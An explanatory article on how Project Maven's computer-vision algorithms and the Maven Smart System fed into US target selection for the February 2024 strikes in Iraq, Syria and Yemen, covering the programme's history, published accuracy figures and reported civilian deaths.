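# Project Maven algorithms in US target selection for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, 2024

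## What did the US military disclose in February 2024?

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that builds machine-learning tools for military intelligence and targeting. Its best-known tools use computer vision to find and label objects, such as vehicles or rocket launchers, in images, video or radar data. On 26 February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters for operations in the Middle East, said publicly that these tools had played a part in American air strikes. According to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, which reported her interview, Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets that US aircraft hit in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. AI had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

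A detection is an object that an algorithm has flagged in an image but nobody has yet confirmed. A target is a person, object or place that humans have vetted and approved for attack. Bloomberg's report uses "target" for both, so a quick reader can easily conclude that software chose what to bomb, which is more than Moore claimed.

### Project Maven before 2024

By 2017 the US military had spent a decade and a half buying drones with high-resolution cameras, and the analysts who watched the footage could not keep up. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks related to watching video. They usually typed what they spotted into a spreadsheet by hand.

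Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the Project Maven team on 26 April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), limited the team's first job to supplying algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). Work also wrote that the team should bring similar technology to other parts of defence intelligence once it had succeeded with surveillance.

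Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, said at a conference that summer that the team would begin with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* also quotes him as saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

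*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the programme, reports that the first algorithms reached Somalia by the end of 2017, and that special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that part of the trouble was that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted viewers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave a more favourable account at the time, reporting that Maven's tools were already helping in the fight against ISIS and that their users praised them strongly. By both accounts, Maven was in the field years before Moore's interview. In 2018, Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

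Google was an early supplier, signing a contract in September 2017 to provide AI tools for analysing drone footage. When its staff found out, more than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google then published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

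The protest mainly changed who did the work. Kraus recounts that Google's algorithms continued to support Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ran out, and that another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google has since returned to military work. It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and in 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked.

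Cukor had wanted Google to provide both the algorithms and a display on which soldiers could see the algorithms' results, a sort of Google Earth for war. After Google's decision, he asked Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, to build the display. Palantir at first did not want to build just a user interface, Manson told Hendrix, but Cukor persuaded the company, and over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with other firms, which became the Maven Smart System.

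The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how the corps and a group of technology companies developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. From 2022 the corps also used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, 267 of them on the busiest day.

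"Maven" can therefore mean either the algorithms, which produce detections from images, or the Maven Smart System, the platform that shows those detections and other data on one map and carries a target through to approval. Each can be used without the other. The platform displays plenty of information that no algorithm produced, and Maven's early users viewed detections in the drone-video software they already had. Both are decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a human decision but does not itself fire a weapon. In the interview, Moore spoke of computer vision and of "Maven". Bloomberg's report mentions neither the Maven Smart System nor Palantir, so it does not establish which software CENTCOM's staff were viewing when they drew up the list for 2 February.

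### From the attack in Jordan to the interview

Militias had been attacking US troops in Iraq and Syria almost daily since mid-October 2023 (Myers, 2024, *40 militants killed in strikes on Iraq and Syria, Pentagon says*). On 28 January 2024 a drone struck a US base in Jordan, wounding dozens of people and killing three Army sergeants, whom the Department of Defense's *U.S. Strikes Targets in Iraq and Syria* names as William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett. US intelligence attributed the attack to the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, an umbrella group of Iranian-backed militias.

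The American response began at 4 p.m. Washington time on 2 February. CENTCOM (2024) announced that its forces had hit command and intelligence centres, stores of rockets, missiles and drones, and supply facilities. The sites belonged to militia groups and their sponsors in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. B-1 bombers flown from the United States took part, alongside aircraft already in the region.

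Two officials took questions that evening in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call on U.S. Military Operations in the Middle East* (2024). John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, said the bombing had lasted about 30 minutes. Lieutenant General Douglas Sims of the Joint Staff said the military had been planning since it was first asked to look at a response, and that the timing had depended on clear weather. When reporters pressed Kirby on why the military had chosen these targets, he said the militias and their Iranian sponsors had used the facilities to attack Americans. He did not mention algorithms in those answers, and CENTCOM's written statement contains nothing about AI.

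On 5 February, Pentagon press secretary Pat Ryder gave a first assessment of the damage (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing 2/05/24 Transcript*, 2024). Within the week, the Pentagon also knew of a report that the strikes had killed one civilian, and CENTCOM was still assessing the report.

Accounts of Maven often repeat that its algorithms assisted "85 airstrikes". The figure is Bloomberg's, and it does not match what the military counted.

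| Unit | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 7 (three in Iraq, four in Syria) | Kirby, on the White House call |
| Targets hit | more than 85 | CENTCOM |
| Precision munitions | more than 125 | CENTCOM |
| Targets destroyed or functionally damaged | more than 80 | Ryder, in the Rev transcript |
| "Air strikes" | more than 85 | Bloomberg |

Each of the seven facilities contained multiple targets, as Sims explained, and each target took about one and a half munitions on average. CENTCOM's statement gives no number of "air strikes", a term that can mean one bomb, one aircraft's attack or the whole half-hour operation. Bloomberg appears to have reported the number of targets as the number of airstrikes. The difference matters a little because "85 airstrikes" suggests 85 separate operations, each with its own AI-assisted decision, when the military described one planned operation against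 seven places.

Meanwhile, the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. On 3 February, US and British forces struck 36 Houthi targets at 13 locations. US forces acting alone also destroyed Houthi missile launchers that were ready to fire and unmanned boats that had been prepared for use. Ryder called the actions in Yemen "separate and distinct" from the strikes in Iraq and Syria.

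Moore's interview came out three weeks later; The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* is dated 26 February. She was well placed to know which tools CENTCOM had adopted, as she was the first person to hold her post and had been in it since about September 2022, but she did not pick targets. Her job, as she described it in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, was to advise the commander, help teams already doing good work, and try out new technology before handing it to its users. "I am not the user," she told the audience. She has since been replaced. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2025), which names her successor, the Navy had mobilised Moore, a reservist, to serve overseas.

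She told Bloomberg that US forces in the Middle East had spent about a year trying out computer-vision algorithms in exercises, running them on satellite imagery and other data. Then Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel retaliated in Gaza, and Iranian-backed groups stepped up their attacks across the region. "October 7th everything changed," she said. She said CENTCOM then began using the algorithms in real operations, which she called "a pretty seamless shift", and that by February its forces were looking for "an awful lot" of rocket launchers.

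The exercises were probably those of Digital Falcon Oasis, a series that Moore described at the CSIS event. In each 90-day round, military users try a piece of software, find out where it breaks and tell the engineers, who bring a new version to the next round. By Moore's account, a tool has succeeded when a user agrees that it saved time, made them safer or made them better at the mission. This is a sensible way to find out whether people will use a tool, but it doesn't measure how often a detection is right. Users would presumably not stay satisfied for long with a tool that was constantly wrong.

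### How far Moore's words go

The central claim, that algorithms helped narrow down the targets of the 2 February strikes, is Bloomberg's paraphrase of Moore. None of Moore's quoted sentences mentions that date. The closest is "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," which covers the whole period since October. There is no particular reason to doubt the paraphrase, but it is the only account of what the algorithms did in those strikes.

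The summary is also vague about what the algorithms did. Bloomberg describes them both as narrowing down targets, which means discarding some of many candidates, and as identifying where threats might be, which means searching the ground for new ones. An algorithm could do either job, but the risks differ. A bad search tool puts harmless objects in front of analysts, while a bad filter hides things they ought to see.

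Moore said Maven's AI helped find potential targets but did not verify them or deploy weapons against them. She also gave assurances about human checks and said that, in exercises, a separate AI tool for recommending how to attack had done worse than people.

Moore did not say how many of the 85 or more targets an algorithm had found first. Her statement would be true if software scanning satellite images had flagged a row of launchers that no analyst had noticed, and the launchers were then added to the target list. It would also be true if the software had drawn a box around a truck in the yard of a militia headquarters that analysts had already watched for months.

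The types of target give some reason to think the algorithms played a modest role, at least in Iraq and Syria. Many of the targets were headquarters, warehouses and supply sites. Computer vision can label a building or a vehicle, but an overhead image does not show who uses a warehouse or whether they used it to attack Americans. Kirby said that the military had "clear, irrefutable evidence" on that point, and such evidence would normally come from intercepted communications, informants or long observation. The algorithms may have helped most with targets that move. Sims guessed that the militias had moved people while they waited for the American response, and quick checks of fresh imagery would have been useful in those five days. This is inference, though, and Moore described no such step.

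Moore's claim about Yemen and the Red Sea is less specific and names no strike, date or place. Bloomberg added, in a sentence that combines statements from two sources, that CENTCOM had reported destroying "several" such launchers and vessels during February. That sentence does not show whether the objects US weapons destroyed were the same ones AI had found. The claim is technically plausible because computer vision is well suited to detecting launchers in the open and boats on the water, but it cannot be matched to any of the attacks that the Pentagon announced that month.

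Bloomberg called the interview the "strongest known confirmation" that the US military was using computer vision to identify enemy targets that its weapons then hit. That wording does not rule out earlier uses or hints, and there had been at least one prominent hint. On 20 September 2021 Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, told a conference that his service had that year "deployed AI algorithms for the first time to a live operational kill chain", meaning the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. He said the purpose was automated target recognition.

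Kendall gave no details of the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition* reports that when the magazine asked the Air Force what he had meant, a spokesman replied in milder terms that the algorithms were among the tools intelligence staff used and helped them deliver intelligence sooner. Neither man said that a weapon had hit anything the software recognised. Moore disclosed more than Kendall by linking the algorithms to a known operation, with a date and a public list of the kinds of places US forces bombed. Outsiders have had few other ways to learn about Maven, because its budget is classified and, as Kraus notes, the programme has for years been exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

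## How do the algorithms help find a target, and how often are they wrong?

Moore gave Bloomberg no error rate in February 2024 and said little about how a detection becomes a target. The fullest public accounts of both come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System. CENTCOM may have worked in a similar way. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla championed the system at the corps and, according to CSET, continued to champion rapid experimentation when he led CENTCOM. Still, the corps's exercises are only indirect evidence of what CENTCOM did that February.

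### From an image to a strike

Before an algorithm can find a militia's truck-mounted rocket launcher parked in open desert, people have to collect pictures of similar launchers and label them, typically by drawing a box around each one and entering what it is. The software is then adjusted until its boxes mostly match theirs. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the images because they were fed up. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success.

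The trained algorithm runs on new images as they arrive. CENTCOM's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Sources that can inform a targeting decision include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer vision processes only the imagery.

If the algorithm recognises the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not hit, such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The system can presumably outline a school only if someone has already mapped it.

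An analyst then accepts or rejects the box. At the CSIS event in September 2024, Moore said that CENTCOM staff next start with a "point of interest", such as something shooting into the Red Sea, and put it through target development, a set of reviews and approvals to establish that it is a valid target. It then goes through nomination and approval, which involve more organisations. In the corps's exercises, according to CSET, soldiers narrow the candidates to those they may lawfully attack, rank them, and assign each one to a unit that can fire.

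The platform can also help choose the weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

| Step | Software | People | Evidence for CENTCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the images | Flags possible launchers | Supply labels and check results | Moore, in Bloomberg |
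| Verify the detection | Displays it beside other data | Accept or reject it | Moore, in Bloomberg |
| Vet and rank the target | Passes the file between offices | Judge whether it is lawful and worth attacking | Moore, at the CSIS event, in outline |
| Choose a weapon | Proposes and ranks options | Make the choice | Moore, in Bloomberg, on exercises only |
| Approve and fire | Carries the request and the order | Decide and release the weapon | Moore, in Bloomberg, in general terms |
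| Assess the damage | Shows the feeds and stores reports | Judge what the weapon did | Inferred from the corps, in CSET |

Software has been taking over more of this work. Manson told Hendrix that the people building the platform in 2023 and 2024 counted six points in the decision cycle where humans had acted. By their count, computers were replacing humans at three of those points, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor.

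Bloomberg's report on the interview did not make clear whether CENTCOM was using the platform as well as the algorithms. In *Applications for Decision Advantage*, a set of slides dated 20 February 2024, CENTCOM's chief data officer, Mike Foster, listed the Maven Smart System among the applications in use there and "Computer Vision via Maven" among its AI tools (Foster, 2024). Staff therefore probably used the platform to prepare the strikes of 2 February, though this is not certain.

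Foster's slides also suggest that much of the benefit came from shared data and workflow software rather than from object recognition. CENTCOM had previously used spreadsheets, presentation slides, emails and phone calls, and people tracked the different versions by hand. The software cut the time needed to nominate and approve a "dynamic" target, one that planners had not selected in advance, from days to hours. Moore said at the CSIS event that CENTCOM ran its new targeting tools alongside the old process during real strikes and switched over only when the users said they were ready.

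### The published accuracy figures

The best-known figures compare Maven with human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. They come from Manson's Bloomberg feature "AI Warfare Is Already Here", published on 28 February 2024, two days after the Moore interview. Most people know them second-hand from accounts such as *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* or York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Manson later reported results from other places.

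| Setting | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, drone video | From 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | Not given | About 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | Not given | About 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 2022 | Detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |
| 18th Airborne Corps, identifying tanks | Reported February 2024 | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | York |
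| The same task in snow | Reported February 2024 | Maven about 30% | York |
| Ukraine, long after Maven arrived | Not given | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The evidence points clearly to Maven doing worst in snow, though some retellings of the feature say desert. York says snow, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that the training data was skewed towards deserts and that performance dropped elsewhere. Manson herself told The Wire China that algorithms trained in the desert or the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine, where they could not recognise objects in the snow. Much of Iraq, Syria and Yemen looks more like the training images than Ukraine does, so for the 2024 strikes the 30 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for a launcher on open sand, though it may not be for one among trees or buildings.

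Scores fell between Afghanistan and the Philippines for the same reason. An algorithm learns to recognize an object partly by its contrast with its usual surroundings, and in the Philippines the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The objects were different too. In Ukraine the algorithms also failed to tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. In response, the Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, and the scores eventually recovered.

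An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. At the CSIS event, Moore said that many models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above if there are tyres on its wings. She complained that the command spends a lot of effort for very little gain if a model is updated only twice a year, or if users cannot tell its developers that the enemy has begun to cover things with tarps. CENTCOM was then preparing a competition in which five groups of its staff would test models that users could relabel and retrain without an engineer. This was seven months after the February strikes, so slow updates were evidently still a problem when the strikes took place.

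None of the published accuracy figures is for CENTCOM, rocket launchers or boats, and there appears to be no public figure for the models CENTCOM used in February 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's computer-vision work in January 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency has helped commands by improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no number, test or date. NGA began a pilot programme to set a government standard for assessing such models only in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, still calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the military is discovering as it goes.

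Moore gave the closest thing to a CENTCOM verdict on AI performance in November 2023, when she told an online event that it was "still quite up and down", as Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023) reports. She said that in a conflict, officials would more often than not put AI aside, or use it only in very select contexts where they felt certain of the risks. This is somewhat inconsistent with what she told Bloomberg three months later, that CENTCOM had moved smoothly to using Maven in operations after 7 October.

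Both statements can be true if finding objects in images was one of the select contexts. Moore also said in November that AI suited tasks where staff had a good chance of noticing a mistake. Analysts arguably have a good chance of noticing a false detection of a launcher, since they can look at the same picture, but not of noticing a missed launcher, because no box appears to prompt them to look.

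### What "60 percent" leaves out

The published results use different measures. Kraus's figure for Somalia is the share of detections that were wrong. The 60 percent for tanks seems to be the share of real tanks that Maven recognised, although neither York nor *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* defines it. An algorithm can do well on one measure and badly on the other, especially when it is looking for something rare.

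In an example with invented numbers, an algorithm scans 10,000 objects in satellite images, 20 of which are rocket launchers. It finds 60 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else.

- Launchers found: 60 percent of 20, or 12. It misses the other 8.
- False detections: 1 percent of 9,980, or about 100.
- Boxes on the analyst's screen: about 112, of which roughly one in nine contains a launcher.

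The algorithm has still sorted about 9,890 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99 percent. Software that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.8 percent. To judge how much the analyst must correct, one needs to know the algorithm's precision (the share of flagged objects that are real) and its recall (the share of real objects that it flags). Neither figure is public for the February strikes.

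The result also depends on whether staff use the algorithm to search the ground, as here, or to trim an existing list. If they give the same software 200 objects they already suspect, 100 of which are launchers, it will flag 60 launchers and one harmless object. Nearly every box is now right, but an officer who kept only the boxed objects would drop 40 real launchers from the list.

At the Ukrainian figure of ten false detections per square kilometre, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce a thousand of them. CENTCOM's models may have done much better over desert or open sea, but analysts would need a very low rate of false detections to search large parts of Yemen without getting more than they could check.

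The algorithms' errors don't show that the military would have done better without them. At the soldiers' 84 percent rate, people would find about 17 of the 20 launchers in the example, but only if they looked at all 10,000 objects. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also thought the comparison was unfair, because algorithms could cover more ground than any human and pass what they found to people for checking.

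Speed can matter as much as accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. This is a single case, and Maven's supporters have good reason to repeat it, but it fairly illustrates what the tools do well.

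### Advice on how to attack

Once staff have a list of targets, they must decide what order to hit them in and which weapons to use. In late 2023 CENTCOM held exercises with an AI recommendation engine that proposed both. Moore told Bloomberg that these systems "frequently fell short" of humans on both the order of attack and the best weapon, but she gave no scores. Foster still listed recommendation engines among the command's AI tools in February 2024.

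Her verdict was about the software of 2023, and later tests by the US Air Force had different results. In a mid-2025 test, machines took under ten seconds to produce recommendations that were about as accurate as those of human teams, according to the U.S. Department of War. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a test that September, 97 percent of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the human planners. The gap is large, although comparing the best machine with typical human performance favors the machines somewhat, and the software tested was not CENTCOM's.

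By 2026 the Maven Smart System included a tool called Target Workbench. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said it helps develop a target, the weapon to pair with it and the order of attack. Nothing public indicates that CENTCOM relied on such advice for the February 2024 strikes.

### Language models came later

Recent accounts of Maven often discuss large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, but Moore was describing a different kind of algorithm. Palantir announced only in November 2024, nine months after the strikes, that it would bring Claude to classified networks through the software layer that the Maven Smart System uses for language models. A 2023 Palantir video shows an analyst asking an AI assistant about a battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action, but CSIS notes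 that the video illustrated planned capabilities.

Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models speed up the work that leads to a decision, rather than finding targets through computer vision. A former Maven technology chief told her that they can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. The Pentagon's 2026 claims about how many targets it can strike in a day depend on both technologies, so they are a poor guide to what CENTCOM could do in February 2024 with computer vision and a shared map.

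## Were civilians killed in strikes that used the algorithms?

The US military accepts that its strikes on the night of 2 February 2024 killed a civilian, a 20-year-old construction student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. According to Moore, Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for those strikes. No public evidence shows whether an algorithm helped choose the target near al-Rawi, and CENTCOM has given two different answers to that question.

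### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Al-Rawi lived in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The Independent investigated his case with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in wars. According to the newspaper's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), he heard noise overhead, stepped out of his house and was standing next to a parked car when a US missile destroyed it. His brother Anmar, a nurse, says in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that rescue workers searched around the car with flashlights and found human remains, which Anmar had to identify. The family took two days to gather all the remains.

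The Airwars incident file on al-Qaim describes a residential neighbourhood where armed groups stored large amounts of weapons, according to local people who spoke to Reuters. US forces said a secondary explosion after the strike caused some of the damage. Airwars counts one to three civilians reported killed and 11 to 15 injured, along with three to five medical staff of the Popular Mobilisation Forces (PMF), an alliance of Iranian-backed forces partly integrated into the Iraqi state. The file also records 11 other PMF deaths.

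Most of Airwars' sources, including people it spoke to directly, said that al-Rawi and a second man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, did not belong to any armed group. One source listed both among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade, so Airwars includes the two men only in its maximum count of civilian deaths.

Three official documents followed. The Inherent Resolve task force (CJTF-OIR), the US-led coalition command in Iraq and Syria, published its finding in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024). A month later the family received a letter of condolence. The last document was the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), which the Department of Defense must send to Congress.

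| Record | Date | Harm recorded for the night of 2–3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars' incident files | Updated after December 2024 | Al-Qaim: one to three civilians killed. Al-Mayadeen, Syria: one woman injured |
| Task force report | 31 December 2024 | Two civilians "more likely than not" killed, al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen taken together |
| Condolence letter | 29 January 2025 | The death of al-Rawi, by name, with no circumstances |
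| Pentagon annual report | July 2025 | One man killed in al-Qaim, unnamed |

The letter links al-Rawi to the unnamed man in the annual report. The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths excludes people who lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, so by including him, the Pentagon in effect rejected the claim that he was a fighter. He is the only civilian the Pentagon acknowledges killing in an air strike anywhere in 2024. The only other death in its report for that year was that of a child at a weapons range in Syria.

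It is unclear who the task force's second victim was. It may have been al-Jughaifi or someone in Syria, although the Airwars file on al-Mayadeen contains no specific report of a civilian death. The Pentagon warns that its figures may differ from the task force's because the task force reports harm by the whole coalition, but the task force attributed both deaths to a US strike, so that hardly explains this gap. The gap may be a clerical error. For a strike in Iraq's Babylon province in December 2023, the task force reported one person killed and two injured, while the annual report lists two killed and one injured.

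The unit that assessed the al-Qaim strike did not visit the site or interview witnesses. It relied on intelligence reports, imagery, public sources and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry. The Pentagon says the weather was good and airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike. In 2025 the Pentagon was still considering whether to offer the family a payment. Anmar al-Rawi told Airwars that the family had received nothing from the US military, and CENTCOM declined to comment.

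### CENTCOM's two answers

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later told them that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

The first answer may mean only that the file contains no reference to AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and says that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. Investigators who do not ask about software are unlikely to find any indication of it. If that happened here, the two answers are roughly consistent.

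The second answer is strange if taken literally. The Pentagon dates al-Rawi's death to the night of 2–3 February and places it in al-Qaim, so it is hard to see which other operation the strike could have belonged to. However, CENTCOM may well not know whether an algorithm had flagged this target. Moore never said that software had contributed to all 85 or more targets. If it contributed to five, there is no special reason to think this was one of them.

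Airwars reasonably phrased its headline as a question. Its article goes further than Bloomberg's in places, stating that Moore had declared the targets "identified" with the algorithms' support. It also warns that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq, although the published figure appears to be for snow. Al-Rawi's death is an acknowledged civilian death from a set of strikes that a senior official linked to AI, but this does not establish that AI selected the target of the strike that killed him.

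An unnamed American official told Arabi21, a news outlet cited in the Airwars file, that US forces also hit a few "dynamic" targets that emerged at the start of the operation, including drone launch sites and an air-defence missile site. New detections would be most useful for targets like these, but no public evidence connects the parked car to them.

### Wrong target or bystander?

Even if an algorithm did flag something in that street, whether a misidentification contributed to al-Rawi's death would depend on what US forces meant to hit, which the Pentagon has not said. The algorithm could have labelled an ordinary car as a military vehicle, and analysts could have accepted the label. Better computer vision might prevent that kind of error. If the car was a legitimate target, al-Rawi died as a bystander, and accurate detection of the car would not have saved him. US forces may also have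 aimed at something else nearby.

CENTCOM's account suggests that the man killed was a bystander. It told The Independent that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, the forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property that staff make before a strike. Staff can follow the rules for such an estimate and still not anticipate that a man will come outside because he hears a noise. But the military reached this conclusion without talking to anyone who was there, and staff could have followed the process correctly and still been wrong about the target.

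According to The National's *US says it killed civilian in Syria drone strike last year* (2024), CENTCOM acknowledged that a drone strike in May 2023 had killed a civilian after US forces misidentified their intended al-Qaeda target. CENTCOM has made no such admission about al-Rawi, and nobody has reported that AI played a part in the 2023 strike.

The Pentagon's annual report does not mention the reported deaths of the PMF medical staff. The PMF accused the United States of targeting its medical units and hospitals in al-Qaim, and said that five people had died at one of them. The laws of war protect medical staff even when they serve an armed force, but such staff are not necessarily civilians, so a report on civilian casualties may leave them out.

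### Yemen

By 1 February 2025, CENTCOM had not accepted that its operations in Yemen in 2024 had harmed any civilians, according to the Department of Defense. CENTCOM was still assessing eight reports from non-governmental organisations.

The department, now called the Department of War, published its next *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* in August 2026. It gives no outcome for those eight reports. It says that CENTCOM was assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen as of February 2026, but doesn't make clear whether any were from 2024. So more than two years after Moore said that AI had helped find rocket launchers in Yemen, the public still has no official finding on whether the 2024 strikes killed civilians.

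The same report acknowledges that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians, 80 of them at the port of Ras Isa. For a strike near Saada, its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses those figures. If the text is right, the total falls to 132. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a toll of at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during the 2025 campaign, and notes that critics have often accused earlier annual reports of undercounting.

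The Pentagon's report does not say whether AI assisted any of these strikes. An image recognition error seems unlikely to explain the deaths at Ras Isa, because planners presumably knew they were bombing a port. Airwars says most of the dead were port staff, so the more important question is what the planners expected to happen to the people working there.

### The van at Barisha

The most direct reported link between a Maven detection and civilian deaths comes from 2019. On 26 October, US special forces raided the hideout of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most US surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men in a van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled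 Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

The software's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Earlier reporting, including NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi raid* (2023), does not mention it. NPR obtained a redacted copy of the military's own assessment, which concluded that the men had posed a threat because they ignored warning fire. An aircraft had fired the warning shots only about 15 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The only evidence the military offered that the men were combatants was the troops' split-second judgement. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, called the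 case a misidentification.

CENTCOM said in 2024 that it was close to finishing a second review, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid* (2024). Shabibi reports that CENTCOM never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. The people who decided that the van was hostile appear to have made the error, but without the detection they might not have noticed the van in time to attack it. Published error rates therefore do not capture every way a detection can contribute to a civilian's death.

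### Deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares Airwars' data on Somalia for the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The news site Bot Mutiny gives the figures in its summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row of the table is calculated from those figures.

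| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians reported killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about two-thirds of the additional deaths. The strikes also became deadlier on average, but only about nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, and with numbers that small, the difference in the share that harmed civilians could be due to chance.

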